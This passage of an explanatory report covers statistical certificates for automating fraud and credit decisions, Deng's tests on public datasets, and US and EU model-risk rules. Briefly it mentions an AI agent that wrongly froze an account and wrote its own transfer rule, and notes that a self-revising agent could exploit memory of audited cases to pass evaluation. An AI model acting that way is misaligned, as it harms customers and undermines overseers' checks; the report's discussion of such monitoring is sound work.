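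1. Take the audits whose outcomes have arrived, from a window of time chosen before anyone looked at the errors.
2. Count the errors in the region and calculate a cautious upper estimate of its error rate.
3. Add an allowance for the age of the evidence, which is the most the error rate could have risen per day multiplied by the average age of the audits.
4. Automate the region only if the total is within the limit.

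The firm runs this test on a fixed list of thresholds and chooses the ones that automate the most decisions. If the approval and blocking regions overlap, it switches off automatic blocking for that period.

Suppose the limit is 1%, audit results take three days, and the firm pools 35 days of audits. The average age of the evidence is 3 + (35 − 1) / 2, or 20 days. If the firm assumes that the error rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points a day, the allowance is 0.2 points. The audits therefore have to show that the past error rate was below 0.8%.

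If the error rate had really been 0.8%, the chance of finding no errors in n audits would be 0.992ⁿ. That chance falls below 5% when n reaches

log 0.05 / log 0.992 = 373.

So 373 error-free audits are enough for one test at 95% confidence. A single error raises the requirement to 716 under Deng's formula.

A firm that tests ten thresholds for approval and ten for blocking has 20 chances to be misled, and it gets 20 more in every later period. Deng therefore divides the 5% among all the tests. With J thresholds for each of the two actions, each test in period t gets

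(6 × 0.05) / (π² × t² × 2J).

These shares add up to no more than 5% however long the system runs. With ten thresholds, each test in the first period gets about 0.15%, and the number of error-free audits needed rises from 373 to 808. The number needed is 981 in the second period and 1,655 in the thirtieth.

Pooling more days provides more audits but makes the evidence older. If analysts audit 25 payments a day in the region, the first-period requirements are:

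| Days pooled | Audits collected | Average age | Allowance | Error-free audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 12.5 days | 0.125 points | 739 |
| 35 | 875 | 20 days | 0.2 points | 808 |
| 180 | 4,500 | 92.5 days | 0.925 points | about 8,650 |

Only the 35-day window collects enough. If the firm waited the full 120 days for cardholders to dispute payments, the average age for that window would be 137 days and the allowance would be 1.37 points. This exceeds the entire limit, so no number of error-free audits would be enough. A firm with a strict limit therefore has to investigate audited payments promptly instead of waiting for disputes.

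An approved payment is fairly easy to audit because an analyst can contact the cardholder. For a blocked payment, somebody has to find out whether the buyer was honest, either by asking or by letting some blocked payments through at random. A lender could verify that its refusals were correct only by lending to some of the people it would have refused.

### Tests on recorded payments

Deng tested the framework on three public datasets with recorded outcomes. IEEE-CIS contains online payments, ULB-Worldline contains two days of European card payments, and Elliptic++ contains Bitcoin transactions labelled as lawful or illicit. Deng simulated the audits by revealing the outcomes of randomly chosen cases after three days, three hours or three of the Bitcoin data's time steps, depending on the dataset.

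| Dataset | Limit on fraud among approvals | Audit rate | Automated | Reviewed by people | Actual fraud among approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 2% | 10% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.39% |
| ULB-Worldline | 0.1% | 20% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.014% |
| Elliptic++ | 2% | 30% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.93% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100% because analysts also audit some of the automated cases. On IEEE-CIS, analysts decide the 15.6% of cases that the system leaves to them and audit a tenth of the other 84.4%, so they review about 24% of cases in total.

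These results assume zero drift, so they make no allowance for the error rate rising over time. On IEEE-CIS, allowing for a rise of 0.02 percentage points a day reduced automation from 84.4% to 53.0%, and allowing for 0.05 points reduced it to 5.4%. Fraudsters adapt, so zero is the least believable allowance for a fraud system, and the automation rates in the table are best read as upper limits for these models and audit rates.

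Of the three datasets, only Elliptic++ supplied enough evidence for automatic blocking. On the other two, the system automated only approvals. On the first test day of one IEEE-CIS run, the firm would have had 6,643 audits with 85 errors, which put the upper estimate of the error rate at 1.906%, below the 2% limit. The system approved 2,777 payments, blocked none and left 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) later turned out to be fraudulent.

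A system can stay within such a limit and still miss a lot of fraud. About 3.7% of the IEEE-CIS test payments were fraudulent, so the results imply that the system automatically approved roughly a third of the fraudulent payments. In a fourth test, on synthetic bank account applications, Deng had specified in advance that the largest allowance should stop all automation. The system still automated 99.2% of applications, probably because only 1.3% were fraudulent, so approving every application without a model would have met the 2% limit.

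Under the certificate, a $5 fraud and a $5,000 fraud also count as one error each. On ULB-Worldline, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the payments approved. The certificate applies to the underlying probability of error, so actual errors in a given batch can still exceed the limit. On Elliptic++, they did so in 19.6% of cases, counting each action in each period as one case. Some of these may be due to chance in small batches, but others may reflect the change that is assumed not to happen when the allowance is set to zero.

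Deng also tried a simpler policy that set the thresholds once, using earlier audits. It needed fewer reviews than the certificate on ULB-Worldline (29.1%) and Elliptic++ (39.4%), and its average errors were also within the limits. But a fixed policy can't withdraw permission when the audits get worse, as the certificate does.

### Too few audits and too many

An audit of an automated payment helps to justify automation later, but it takes up an analyst's time now. In a separate set of IEEE-CIS runs, also with a three-day delay, the total workload was lowest when analysts audited 10% of payments. The two middle columns below follow from Deng's totals and audit rates:

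| Audit rate | Payments left to analysts | Audits of automated payments | Total reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

At an audit rate of 5%, evidence accumulates too slowly and analysts must decide more payments themselves. Raising the rate from 10% to 20% spares them another 2.8% of payments but adds audits of 9.1%. The best rate depends on the data. On the other two datasets, low audit rates left almost everything to analysts, and with no delay, a 20% rate gave the lowest workload.

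Delay makes the trade-off worse because the firm pays for each audit immediately but benefits only when the result arrives. When analysts audited 10% of ULB-Worldline payments, certificates were available 25.4% of the time with no delay and 2.9% with a seven-hour delay.

Review workloads can also peak far above their average. On ULB-Worldline, analysts had to review 46% of payments on average, but a team able to review half of all payments would have fallen short in 41% of the simulated hours, and in some hours analysts had to review everything. The automation rate ranged from about 33% to 96% across ten runs that differed only in which payments were randomly chosen for audit. Replacing the fraud model with a simple logistic regression also reduced automation on IEEE-CIS from 84.4% to 35.6%.

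### Who sets the allowance?

The firm has to choose the allowance before looking at the audit errors, and its past audits may not help much. Deng used each dataset's earlier audits to estimate how much the error rate among approvals might rise from one period to the next. The estimates were typically 8 to 16 times the entire limit. Fraud had not been that volatile, but there were too few audits to rule out such large increases.

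If the allowance is too small, the guarantee weakens by a known amount. In the example with evidence 20 days old, suppose the firm assumed the error rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, but it can rise by 0.03. The allowance is then 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points too small, so the certificate guarantees an error rate of at most 1.4% instead of 1%.

Deng also simulated regions whose true error rate was slightly above the limit. With the correct allowance, the test wrongly authorised them at most 4.1% of the time. With half the correct allowance, it did so up to 60.6% of the time. An allowance 50% too large almost eliminated these mistakes, but it also cut the average chance of authorising a safe region from 29.5% to 1.2%. A firm that wants to save on analysts therefore has a strong incentive to choose a low allowance, and it won't be able to tell from its current data that the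 allowance is too low. Someone who doesn't benefit from the automation should probably set the allowance.

The certificate also assumes that the model and the list of thresholds stay fixed during the evaluation, which is a problem for monitoring agents that revise their own rules. Coinbase's SR-Fraud system updates its rules every week using outcomes that are at least two weeks old, so it would never have outcomes from the current rules before the next update. The firm could run old audited payments through the new rules, but this is a fair test only if the agent didn't use those payments to write the rules, and an agent with a memory may already have notes on them. The safest approach is to hide some audits from the agent and freeze each version long enough to test it.

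A system can have a valid certificate even if its errors all fall on one group. Suppose it blocks 10,000 payments, of which at most 5% may be honest, and 400 are. The system is within its limit, but all 400 could come from the same small group of customers, whose payments it blocks every time. A firm that cares about a particular group would have to certify that group separately, with several hundred audits for that group alone.

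### American guidance

American bank supervisors let each bank decide how much evidence is enough. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

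The guidance covers conventional statistical and AI models, including most scorecards and fraud models. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real-world outcomes and monitoring whether it still performs as expected. A bank that does this would notice if approved borrowers defaulted more often than its scorecard predicted, or if disputes on approved payments rose.

A bank that compares predictions with recorded outcomes would not notice wrongful refusals. The guidance's passages on comparing outcomes and on monitoring don't mention outcomes that are missing because the bank refused the case. In the earlier example, every applicant would repay, but the lender refuses 90% of them. The comparison would show only that the model is slightly cautious, because it predicts 95% repayment and all the accepted applicants repay. The guidance does recommend that independent experts challenge a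 model's data and assumptions, so a reviewer who knows about selective labels could raise the problem.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. Banks are supposed to use their general risk management to choose controls for them. The guidance also excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It therefore doesn't cover the agent in the example of the wrongly frozen account, and may not cover the rule it wrote about same-day transfers. The agencies also withdrew their 2021 statement on models used to detect money laundering, the kind of work that agent was doing.

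The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. It also said the agencies would ask "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described this request as planned. There is no clear sign that the agencies had issued it by early December 2026.

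State attorneys general want Congress to control agentic AI more closely, as Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

The OCC has since partly filled the gap for the banks it supervises. On November 4, in *Super Intelligence* (2026), it announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI, including for credit decisions and fraud detection. (Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) suggests judging risk by the consequences of a mistake, the system's authority and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. By that standard, a simple agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

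According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may consider whether an action can be reversed, whether their data are representative, and what new data a system creates through its outputs, logs and feedback. Monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. An examiner could therefore ask whether an agent's verdicts become training labels, or whether its case notes influence later decisions.

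Those questions could reveal that a loop exists, but not how many honest customers the agent has blocked, unless the bank has collected outcomes for some of them. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework creates no new requirements, so it doesn't require the bank to collect those outcomes.

### The European rule on feedback loops

The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the EU AI Act's rule on feedback loops, which applies to high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any such loops.

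Article 15 of the EU AI Act's rule on systems that continue to learn clearly covers a credit model that updates itself on its own results. It less clearly covers a scorecard that engineers replace once a year with a version trained on newer data. One could argue that each version is fixed and doesn't continue to learn, although its training data is missing outcomes for the same reason as the self-updating model's. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15's requirements more generally.

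As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) includes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud. That entry therefore covers a lender's scorecard but not a payment company's fraud model, even if the two have the same feedback loop. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so the current date depends on the outcome of that proposal.

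The rule on feedback loops requires developers to deal with bias but doesn't specify how to measure it. A lender that checks for bias only among accepted applicants can miss it entirely, and could then conclude in good faith that it has no biased outputs to correct. To find the bias, the lender would need evidence about the people it refused, from random approvals or from reviewers who made different decisions about similar applicants. A regulator could make the rule much more effective by asking for that evidence.
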